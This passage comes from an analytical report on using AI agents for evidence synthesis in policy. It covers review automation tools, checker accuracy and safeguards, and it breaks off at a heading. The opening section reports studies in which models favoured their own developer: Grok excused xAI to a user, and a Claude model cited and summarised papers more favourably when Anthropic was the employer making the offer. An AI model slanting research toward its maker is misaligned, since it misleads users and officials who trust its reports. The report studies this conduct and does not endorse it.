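where *Y* is the favourability score and μ its overall mean. The sign before θ/2 is plus if the story concerns the model's own company and minus if it doesn't. Partiality, θ, is therefore the extra favour that a company's models show it once the other influences are accounted for. A value of 1 would mean total praise for the model's own company and total condemnation of the rest.

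| Company | Partiality θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

In one example, a user who had read that xAI's model, Grok, consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza asked how they should change their behaviour towards the company. Grok 4.3 replied that no changes were needed and counted the company's openness in its favour. The effects are mostly small, and nobody would notice them in a single conversation. For all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could mean that developers are reducing the bias, that newer models more often recognise a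 test, or that the pattern is due to chance.

Finke and Casper supplied the articles, so the models did not choose their own evidence. A test by Betley and colleagues comes closer to evidence synthesis. In it, a user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. The companies' names should not affect which papers are relevant.

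Every Claude model tested presented the research as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's showed a slight one against Google. The paper "Crafting a Job" argues that employees can reshape a role to make it more meaningful, an argument that makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. It also summarised the paper as more favourable to moving when the offer was from Anthropic.

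An official who checked those citations would find a real paper and a defensible summary. The bias is visible only when someone compares many answers with the names swapped. A possible conflict of interest was mentioned in 55% of Claude Fable 5's answers about an offer from Anthropic, but in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. The other models' answers almost never mentioned one. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models first, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

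It is unclear whether developers trained their models to protect the company or caused the bias by accident. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to the new identity. If this holds for longer tasks, the instructions that tell a product who made it could affect its reports. Web search might weaken the bias by turning up critical sources, or strengthen it if the agent chooses its queries and sources as selectively as Claude Fable 5 chose papers.

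### The evidence dilemma and the dispute over delay

Governments have to decide before most of these problems are solved, a situation Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that earlier action could have prevented.

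Researchers disagree about how much evidence to demand in the meantime. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton offer a reasonable argument for such a standard. They maintain that no past data exist for calibrating estimates of the risk from very advanced AI, so a strict rule based on such an estimate could impose large costs for no benefit.

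Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard favours whatever is easy to measure and has already happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. Industries have also asked for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

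Casper and colleagues mainly propose treating substantive rules and process rules differently. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for instance by forbidding certain uses. Process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They answer the objection that process rules would burden developers by saying that the largest ones have already promised to do much of what the rules would require, though this answer applies less to small companies. They also address the objection that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the new information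 persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work.

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric makes them sound. In 2025 Bommasani and co-authors returned to the subject in *Science*, arguing that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help generate evidence. The two sides now disagree mostly about who bears the burden of proof until that evidence arrives.

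When policy must meet a high standard of evidence, an agent's fast, cheap synthesis can help officials keep track of a literature that no team can read in full. But applying that standard requires judging how certain the evidence is, and agents usually skip that step. A careless synthesis can also discredit a sound proposal, as invented references discredited South Africa's draft AI policy.

If Casper and colleagues are right, reading speed is not the main obstacle, because much of the important evidence has never been published. A quick search that finds no reports of a harm may then be worth very little. Suppose a certain harm has an even chance of existing. If companies must report incidents, and an existing harm would come to light 80% of the time, finding no reports lowers the probability to

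(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

If reporting is voluntary and the harm would come to light only 10% of the time, finding no reports lowers the probability to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

An agent could write "no evidence of harm was found" both when many studies have tested for harm and when hardly any have. An official learns a good deal from that finding if the studies have been done. If they haven't, a company that wants to delay a rule could still use the agent to produce a well-referenced argument for delay in half an hour.

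## How agents compare with human reviewers

Whether an official should use an agent depends partly on how its mistakes compare with the faults of the official's other options. Delegation means letting an agent do most of a synthesis and relying on the result. The argument for it is that human reviews are slow and contain errors, AI systems now match or beat people at the most laborious steps, and policy deadlines often rule out a full review, so officials who used AI-made syntheses would decide on better evidence than they do now. Each of these claims has some support, but the measurements come from different tools doing different parts of the work.

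### Slow reviews and human errors

Few reviewers dispute that human reviews take too long. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, calls the current way of working "not sustainable going forward". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by the time they were published.

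Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors. Most of these errors are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but some are more serious. *Is Your "Gold Standard" Truly Gold?* (GRADE Working Group, 2026) describes a wider survey, in which Lesley Uttley and her team examined 485 articles and identified 67 problems that can undermine a review. Their list doesn't show how often these problems occur.

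A good human review documents its search and its exclusions, so other people can find the errors. This is an advantage over an agent that keeps no list of rejected studies. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because fewer than half of the published reviews in the sample Cochrane cites gave any information about a protocol or registration.

Errors in human reviews also weaken the tests on which agents score poorly. Most of those tests use a published review as the answer key. If the reviewers overlooked a trial, an agent that finds it gets no credit and may lose points.

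### What otto-SR achieved

The best evidence that AI can match human reviewers comes from otto-SR, a system built on several language models. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues tested it on three steps of a review and compared it with graduate-level researchers on two.

| Task | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
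|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | The same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction, accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Risk of bias, agreement with reference | 345 studies from 12 reviews | 0.74 to 0.98 | Not tested |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible citations in the list that the screener accepts, and specificity is the share of ineligible citations that the screener rejects. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about three of every 100 eligible studies, and the researchers about 18.

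The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database, starting from 146,276 citations. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, and it found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. If all 114 had been available to those authors, they would have found only 56% of them. But some of the additional studies may be newer than the original searches, because the team was also updating the reviews. In the new meta-analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Such a change could matter a great deal to an official, although a result can cross the threshold for significance when the estimated effect has barely changed.

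The screening test used the original reviewers' decisions after full-text reading as its reference standard. It therefore shows that otto-SR agreed with those reviewers more often than the graduate-level researchers did, but it cannot show that otto-SR screens better than the original reviewers. The graduate-level researchers may also have been a fairly weak comparison. They worked in pairs and missed 18% of eligible studies, whereas Flemyng and colleagues estimate that one reviewer working alone wrongly excludes 13%. However, the 13% covers only abstract screening, and a team can lose more studies when it reads full texts.

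The extraction result avoids this problem because the people who settled disagreements didn't know whether each answer came from otto-SR or the researchers. With this blinding, otto-SR still beat the researchers by 13 percentage points.

Results for risk of bias are harder to reconcile with other work. For randomised trials, otto-SR's agreement with the reference was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* describes earlier studies in which models did poorly with the same assessment tool, RoB 2, and accuracy was as low as 57% on some parts. Better prompts or models may explain some of the difference, and so may the measure Cao's team chose, Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses.

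AI tools other than otto-SR have also shown high sensitivity in screening. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested models on five other reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%, so the choice of model matters. All of these models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

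### Revised claims and commercial interest

Cao and his colleagues first released their results in June 2025. The original abstract, which is still on otto-SR's promotional page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, claimed that language models could "autonomously" conduct reviews with "superhuman performance". It also said that the Cochrane work took two days instead of about 12 work-years.

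The revised abstract drops all three claims but keeps the same screening and extraction figures. It adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy before the meta-analyses used otto-SR's output. Cao's May 2026 conference abstract still includes the word "superhuman" and the two-day figure.

The human check matters because eligible studies are rare. A screener with a specificity of 97.9% lets through 2.1% of the ineligible citations. If that rate held for the Cochrane issue, otto-SR would have passed about 3,000 ineligible citations along with 114 eligible studies. Human reviewers with a specificity of 98.1% would have passed nearly 2,800, so the problem isn't specific to AI. But someone has to remove those citations before the meta-analysis, and any claim about speed should include the time this takes.

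The developers also have a commercial interest. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes a company that invites people to sign up for a preview of its product but had not released it publicly as of 2026. The librarian who compiled the page had spoken to the developers but could not assess the tool without access to it. The commercial interest makes a test by outsiders more valuable, although it doesn't make the figures wrong, and the team made its revised claims more modest.

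### How search limits a good screener

An otto-SR user uploads a file of citations, and the system screens that file. An agent given only a question has to find the citations first. If the two steps are separate,

overall recall = search recall × screening sensitivity.

If a search found 60% of the relevant studies, a review screened by otto-SR would include about 58% of all relevant studies (0.60 × 0.967 = 0.58). Even perfect screening could not raise that above 60%. This is how otto-SR can have a screening sensitivity of 96.7% while the average chatbot response in the test by Liu and colleagues found 39.2% of Cochrane's studies.

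The formula also shows how good an agent's search has to be. With a human team screening at 81.7%, the agent comes out ahead if

agent's search recall / team's search recall > 0.817 / 0.967 ≈ 0.84.

If a librarian's search finds 95% of the studies, an agent that screens as well as otto-SR needs to find about 80% to match human reviewers overall. Few agents in published tests have come close to 80% on the open web.

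Better screening would still help agents a lot. In the test by Xie and colleagues, GPT-Researcher retrieved 72.3% of the reviewers' studies but listed only 30.3% in its report. If it had kept 96.7% of those it retrieved, it would have listed about 70%. This estimate is optimistic, because otto-SR reads full texts and the agents in that test often had only abstracts. But it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from how engineers build agents, and that they could reduce it by borrowing the screening step from review software.

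### How researchers test these tools

Research on AI in systematic reviews is extensive and mostly favourable. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies published up to December 2025, which tested models on 440 review tasks. For 64.8% of the tasks, the researchers who ran these studies claimed that the model outperformed whatever they compared it with. For 47.5%, they claimed that it was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications.

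Researchers seldom reported the safeguards that would make such claims convincing. They stated for only one of the 440 tasks that they had locked the test set before adjusting their prompts. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% and a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 eligible studies. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would typically score about 90% by luck alone. In practice the prompts would share many errors, which would make the inflation smaller, but the published score would still be too high.

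Researchers can use a safeguard without reporting it, and Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as having a low risk of bias. Cao is one of the co-authors, so hostility towards automation doesn't explain their criticism. They conclude that reporting has to improve before anyone can recommend routine use.

Reviewers also complain that they do not know how well automation tools work. This was the main barrier reported in a 2022 survey cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool but many had later abandoned one.

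Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes CESAR, a trial designed by Cochrane. While teams update 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews, the researchers will compare human-only work with partly and fully automated work on the same tasks. They will drop a tool if its screening sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity is below 95%. For data extraction, the grounds for dropping a tool include a major error rate above 3%.

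These thresholds are based on users' expectations, as reported in surveys, and they are demanding. The graduate-level researchers in the otto-SR test, who scored 81.7%, would very probably fail the screening rule. Reviewers may be right to hold software to a higher standard, because many teams will use the same tool and repeat its errors. But an official choosing between an agent and a colleague should apply the same standard to both.

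CESAR has no results yet. It will begin with two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which Cochrane's advisers ranked highest among 48 submissions. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, an institute he works for, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. The trial covers screening and data extraction but not the search, so even excellent results would be weak evidence about an agent that finds its own sources.

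### Reviews against a deadline

A Cochrane review would take too long for a minister who needs an answer next week, so the realistic alternative to an agent is a rapid review by one or two people. There is much less evidence on how AI compares with this kind of review.

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct comparison. In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, worked with two UK government departments to review evidence on how new technology affects growth and productivity. Two junior researchers with similar experience received the same briefing and inclusion rules, then worked separately. One used ordinary search and wrote everything without AI. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to screen, summarise and draft.

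| Phase | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) | Change with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 | −7 |
| Selection | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 | −19 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −14 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | +8.75 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −27.25 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time. Analysis and synthesis took 33 fewer hours, but revisions took almost nine hours longer. Senior staff and officials found the first AI-assisted draft stilted and repetitive, and thought it presented each study in isolation. They judged the two final versions similar in quality.

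The comparison had only one person in each arm, so it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the difference between the two people. A 23% gap between two colleagues would not be surprising even if neither used AI. Egan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise a case study.

The breakdown by phase is still useful for judging bolder claims about speed. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) covers a paper from Oxford and Imperial College London, whose authors think that AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster, with human oversight. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job becomes faster by

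1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Analysis and synthesis took up 56% of the human researcher's hours. Even if AI had done both instantly, the review would still have taken 51 hours, making it only 2.3 times as fast. To be twenty times as fast, the whole review would have to take about six hours, including checking the sources and dealing with officials' comments. Newer agents can also do the scanning and selection, which increases the share of the work that AI can speed up, but people still have to check the result.

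Rupa Sarkar, who joined Cochrane as editor-in-chief in March 2026, writes in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that each review done with the AI tools Cochrane has tried has so far taken longer than manual work. She attributes this to the long training that both the software and its operators need. Cochrane checks its work much more strictly than a ministry does, so a ministry might save time with these tools, but it would let more errors through.

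### Two reviews with four papers in common

The human researcher in the British comparison shortlisted 20 studies and the AI-assisted researcher shortlisted 22. Only four studies appeared on both lists. When the researchers entered the same query into Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to the two reading lists, the method gives

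*N* ≈ (*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub>) / *m* = (20 × 22) / 4 = 110,

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared studies. About 110 eligible sources may therefore exist, of which each review covered about a fifth and the two together covered 38.

The estimate depends on the strong assumptions that both researchers drew from the same pool using the same eligibility criteria, that every study was equally likely to be selected, and that being on one list didn't affect a study's chance of being on the other. If both researchers favoured famous papers, the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and the true pool is bigger than 110. If Google Scholar and Elicit reach different parts of the literature, the overlap is too small and the pool may be smaller. The estimate is also imprecise because it divides by an overlap of only four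 studies. Chance alone could produce that overlap from a pool of anywhere from about 40 to 400.

The estimate of 110, though rough, makes an agent's low recall look less bad. In *TaxoBench*, the best of the original seven agents found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited, while a competent person with three weeks of working time may have found about 18% of the eligible sources. The comparison is loose, because the researchers were aiming for a short list of the most important studies and could have included more. Still, an official who rejects agents for missing most of the literature should know that a colleague's rapid review probably misses most of it too.

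Half of the studies on the AI-assisted list focused on the UK, compared with a fifth of those on the human researcher's list, which seems an advantage for a question about the UK. But eight of the 22 AI-assisted studies dated from before 2010, compared with one of the human researcher's 20, and old studies may not be a good guide to the effects of AI or quantum computing.

Egan and colleagues find the results somewhat reassuring because four of the six mechanisms in each review were similar in theme. But the similarity is sometimes slight, as when they pair a finding that larger firms are better able to absorb the high cost of technology with a finding that technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. Both concern cost, but the first suggests that small firms need subsidies, while the second suggests that technology may already be helping them.

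The team also tried something closer to full delegation by giving ChatGPT 4, connected to Consensus, a single 350-word briefing and asking it to go straight to conclusions. The team judged the answer sensible but too general to act on.

### What newer tools change

The tools in that comparison were primitive by current standards. A larger pilot began testing later tools in October 2024. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe how ten researchers used AI on 19 products for Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a programme that supplies quick research to the UK Foreign Office. Fifteen of the products were rapid evidence reviews, each with six days of desk research.

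The researchers tried a general chat tool, a research assistant and a systematic review tool. They classed the tools as "ideal" for four of the 19 products, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. The tools helped most at the start, when researchers were learning about a topic or clarifying the question. Of the researchers' comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. Of their comments on quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative.

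K4DD's questions are hard for software because they are often new, politically contested or little researched. The pilot is therefore a better guide to how software would handle safety policy questions than tests on drug trials are. The research assistant also favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, which is a drawback in a programme about development.

However, the pilot has several weaknesses as a test of research agents. It relied on the researchers' own opinions and had no AI-free version of the same review for comparison. Its rules barred researchers from uploading documents or having the tools write text, which ruled out much of what an agent does. Testing ended in April 2025, and the three tools appear to have been assistants for people rather than agents that carry out a whole review.

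Avis and colleagues give an example of how quickly verdicts on AI tools can change. In 2023 Haman and Školník found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT offered for a literature review did not exist, and advised researchers not to use it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which was very effective at finding real and influential papers, and they reversed their advice. The second test is much better evidence that the references are real than that none are missing, since influential papers are the easiest to find.

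NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) describes a British project that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The researchers tested whether Elicit could repeat a 2025 human study on promoting physical activity among older, disadvantaged people. They also tried Elicit on real health policy questions and asked policy teams how useful the summaries were. A webinar on AI and policy research followed in June 2026, but the project's page gives no results. Any result from the comparison with the 2025 study might overstate Elicit's ability, because Elicit could have found that study and borrowed from it, as agents with open web access seem to have done in SciConBench.

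Elicit has expanded since Lau and Golder tested it. The company now advertises data extraction from up to 40,000 papers per review and reports that draw on up to 200. Elicit also produces the flow diagram required by PRISMA, the main reporting standard for systematic reviews, which shows how many records were excluded at each stage. The higher limits could recover many of the papers that fell below the old cut-off of 500 search results, provided that the search finds them. The company reports 96% accuracy for extracting methods, participants and interventions, but that figure does not cover the studies' results, which an official most needs to get right.

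### Whether delegation would improve decisions

Even if an agent matched a rapid review by a person, officials would not necessarily make better decisions, and no study seems to compare the decisions they reach with and without AI-made syntheses. Whether decisions improve probably depends on what the agent replaces. An official who would otherwise have read nothing, or asked a lobbyist, has a lot to gain from a report that covers a fifth of the literature, while one who would have commissioned a specialist has less to gain and more to lose.

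Averages can also hide the cases that matter most in safety policy. Suppose that AI-made syntheses improve 20 decisions in every 100 and worsen three. Delegation does more good than harm only if the average loss in the three bad cases is less than about 6.7 times (20/3) the average gain in the good ones. That condition would hold easily in many areas of policy, but it might not where a bad decision means approving a sedative with a hidden heart risk. An agent with low recall is most likely to miss that kind of rare finding.

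Errors are worse when many people make the same ones. The two British researchers found mostly different papers, so an official who read both reviews would have learned of nearly twice as many as from either one alone. If each of five independent reviewers had an even chance of missing a crucial study, all five would miss it only 3% of the time. Five departments that ask the same agent get much less protection, because chatbots tend to miss the same studies each time, as Liu and colleagues found. Using agents from several developers would help only to the extent that their searches differ.

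Supporters of delegation can reply that these are arguments for using agents carefully, not for avoiding them. An agent's report costs a few dollars, so an official can order one and still ask a person to do the review. But the officials and senior staff who read the British reviews trusted the human version more because its author could explain every choice in it, which a second report does not supply. Egan and colleagues also think that people are still better at turning findings into recommendations that fit a particular government's political and practical limits.

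In her Nature column, Sarkar argues that developers should stop building tools that imitate a human team writing one review at a time. Experts reviewing malaria treatments for children and experts reviewing them for adults now separately screen and extract data from much of the same research. AI could instead build one structured collection of all the malaria studies, which people would verify once and every later review could use. AI would do the screening and extraction, which otto-SR did well, and people would still choose the question and draw the conclusion. AI safety might benefit even more than medicine, because it has no equivalent of PubMed to start from. However, the checking would need funding and would have to be repeated whenever a new generation of models made the old entries obsolete.

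## Safeguards and how well they work

An official can check an agent's report after it arrives, or set rules beforehand about how the agent searches, who rates the evidence and who is responsible for the result. Each safeguard catches some failures and misses others.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Link and reference checks | Invented works, wrong details, dead pages | Real sources that do not back the claim |
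| Claim-by-claim verification | Unsupported citations, false or overstated claims | Relevant findings the report never mentions |
| Search fixed in advance and logged | Slanted queries, early stopping | Studies outside the chosen databases and terms |
| Second independent search | Missing studies | Studies that both searches miss |
| Required search for contrary evidence | One-sided reports | Contrary evidence that ranks low or that nobody published |
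| Certainty ratings by people | Overconfident conclusions | Gaps in the set of studies the raters receive |
| Disclosure of AI use | Nothing directly, but readers know where to look | Errors that no reader looks for |
| Named human responsibility | Nothing directly, but one person has a reason to check | Errors that person has no time or skill to find |

Researchers have measured link checks and claim verification fairly well. For most of the other safeguards, the evidence is indirect.

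### Links and references

A program that checks links costs almost nothing to run, and in the test by Rao and colleagues it cut the share of dead links from the three larger models to below 1%. It may find few dead links in products that draw their citations from an index of real papers. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) reports only a few unresolved links in the output of Asta, a research assistant whose reports contain about 75 in-text citations each. However, for half of the queries, Asta cited more works than its search had classed as relevant, which a link checker would not detect.

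People rarely check references by hand. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said they lacked guidance on checking citations and hesitated to rely fully on AI to do it. An automatic check would mostly do work that people are not doing now, so the case for requiring one is strong even though it catches only the simplest errors.

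### Checking each claim

The usual automated check compares a sentence with the page it cites. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that this check skips sentences without citations and can approve claims whose sources are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches the wider literature instead.

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to establish what a sentence means in context. It then writes several search queries and summarises the documents it finds. Because a summary may omit a detail that a claim depends on, it also checks each document for answers to specific follow-up questions. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Finally, it gives a verdict with reasons, failing the sentence if any part of it fails.

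The team tested several checkers on 621 claims from 15 agent-written reports in five fields. The team had planted errors in 120 of the claims.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional fact-checker | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, the best earlier agent | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
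| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not reported |

All the systems except the one in the last row ran on GPT-4.1. The gap between 69.1% and 83.4% understates the improvement, because GPT-Researcher approved nearly everything. The published precision and recall imply that it caught only about a quarter of the unsupported claims, while DeepFact-Eval caught a little over three-quarters.

At 83.4% accuracy, a checker misjudges about 25 claims in a report of 150. What those mistakes cost depends on their direction. Leaving aside the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test were unsupported, so a typical report of 150 claims would have about 110 sound ones and 40 unsupported ones. If DeepFact-Eval performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 31 of the 40 unsupported claims, along with 13 sound ones. It would pass the other 106 claims, about nine of them unsupported. (The mistakes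 total 22 instead of 25 because this report has no planted errors.)

The official would then have 44 claims to examine instead of 150, and under 9% of the claims that passed would be unsupported. This is an improvement, but nine unsupported claims would now have a checker's approval, and the policy could depend on any of them. The full check would cost about $174, far more than the few dollars for an agent's report. Checking ten claims at a time would cut that to about $32, with more mistakes.

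The 83.4% may also be somewhat too high, because DeepFact-Eval influenced the labels it was scored against. Experts labelled the claims, then revised their labels after reading challenges from AI checkers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. The experts could reject weak arguments, but if a wrong argument persuaded them, the wrong label would have been counted as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can tune a benchmark to the checker's way of reasoning, and they plan for experts to re-examine the labels periodically. DeepFact-Eval scored 84.6% on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims labelled by other researchers, which suggests that its influence on the labels does not account for most of the 83.4%.

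### "A human will check it"

The same study tested whether experts would do better. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in the field they were checking, and told them that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. The hidden claims were either sound or contained an error the researchers had planted. Working without AI verdicts, the specialists judged 60.8% of them correctly. They must have accepted many of the planted errors, because only 23 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set were sound, and someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84% on a simple supported-or-not scoring.

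Experts did much better when they could read an AI checker's verdict and evidence before deciding. After three rounds with progressively stronger checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%. An official who wants experts to check a report should therefore give them a checker's evidence to challenge, along with the report.

Checking claims also takes a long time. The experts who labelled facts for SciConBench took about six minutes per fact, so a report with 150 claims would need 15 hours. That may be an underestimate, because those experts already had a review to compare each fact with. The checkers for Huang and colleagues' benchmark had to search the literature, and they spent over 400 expert-hours on 944 claims. That is about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds of re-checking, or more than 60 hours for 150 claims.

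Checking AI-written text takes much longer than generating it. Asta answered one sociology question in two and a half minutes, with 58 in-text citations. Checking those at six minutes each would take nearly six hours. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, recommends linking each statement to its source, but notes that frequent errors still leave users with a lot of checking, which reduces the time saved. In the British comparison of two rapid reviews, revisions alone took almost nine hours longer with AI.

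### What a clean sample means

A busy official will probably check a sample. Suppose that five of a report's 100 citations are bad and the official checks 20 at random. The chance of missing all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

If five of a report's 100 citations are bad and an official checks 20 at random, the official will find nothing wrong about a third of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one of the five requires checking 45. A clean sample of 20 is weak reassurance even about much worse reports, because it would still occur about 6% of the time if 12 of the 100 citations were bad.

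Sampling catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, the best model's sources failed to support the claim about 23% of the time. A random sample of 20 citations from a report with that error rate would contain no faults only about once in 200 attempts. A spot check is therefore a good way to reject a report with many faults, but a poor basis for approving a report that passes, because it can miss rare faults.

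*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) proposes that researchers check every reference a model generates, but that a 25% sample spread across different kinds of item is enough for most purposes when a tool extracts data directly from indexed papers. If five of 100 items are bad, a random 25% sample misses all five 23% of the time. If the report contains a single error that matters, the sample misses it 75% of the time.

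It makes more sense to choose which claims to check by their consequences. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* takes this approach to Quicker, an AI system that drafts clinical guidelines in 20 to 40 minutes but extracts numbers with only about 72% precision. The paper recommends that people check the main outcomes of the most influential trials, a sample of borderline studies, the ratings of bias, and whether each recommendation matches its evidence. It rejects a full re-review because that would take away the time saved. If an official's decision rests on ten claims, checking all ten takes about an hour at six minutes each and avoids the risk that a random sample would miss one of them.

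### Why citation checks cannot reveal missing studies

Consider again the sedative with 20 studies, three of which report a heart problem. An agent cites eight of the others. A checker opens all eight, and each one exists and says what the report claims. The result would be exactly the same if those eight were the only studies ever done. By Bayes' rule,

P(studies missing | check passed) = P(check passed | studies missing) × P(studies missing) / P(check passed).

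If omissions from the report do not affect whether the cited studies pass the check, a pass does not change the probability that the official should assign to studies being missing.

In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, the share of supported citations fell when models searched more. This suggests that an agent that cites carefully may not also search carefully. A report with nearly perfect citations may therefore have come from a short search.

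One quick way to look for gaps is to list a few relevant studies before running the agent and check whether it finds them. An agent that finds each relevant study with probability *r* will find all *k* listed studies with probability *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, if the finds are independent. With five studies, that is 59% for an agent with 90% recall and 1% for an agent with 40%. The studies an official already knows are probably famous, and agents favour famous papers, so a pass still overstates recall. If the agent misses a listed study, it has probably missed others too.

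Fixing the search in advance lets a librarian criticise the terms before anyone has seen the results. It also prevents the agent from drifting towards whatever it read first, as it did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. A log of queries and rejected studies lets an outsider repeat the work, but it only helps if someone reads it, and no published test seems to show whether keeping one changes the quality of an agent's report.

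A second search can find what the first missed. If the searches are independent and have recalls *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, their combined recall is

1 − (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>).

If an agent finds 40% of the studies and a librarian independently finds 70%, together they would find 82%. Running the same agent twice would find 64% if the two runs were independent, but the actual figure would be much lower because chatbots keep finding the same studies. The second search should therefore use a different index and preferably be run by a different searcher. The King's College London library guide *Searching for Systematic Reviews & Evidence Synthesis* quotes Lau and Golder's conclusion that Elicit is a useful addition to ordinary searching but cannot replace it.

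Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to require agents to search for contrary evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, such an instruction made one model more accurate and another less accurate, but the task was too artificial to be a good guide to policy work. An official can easily test the idea by asking the agent for the best case on each side in separate sessions and comparing the sources. If the two reports have no studies in common, neither is balanced.

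### Who rates the evidence

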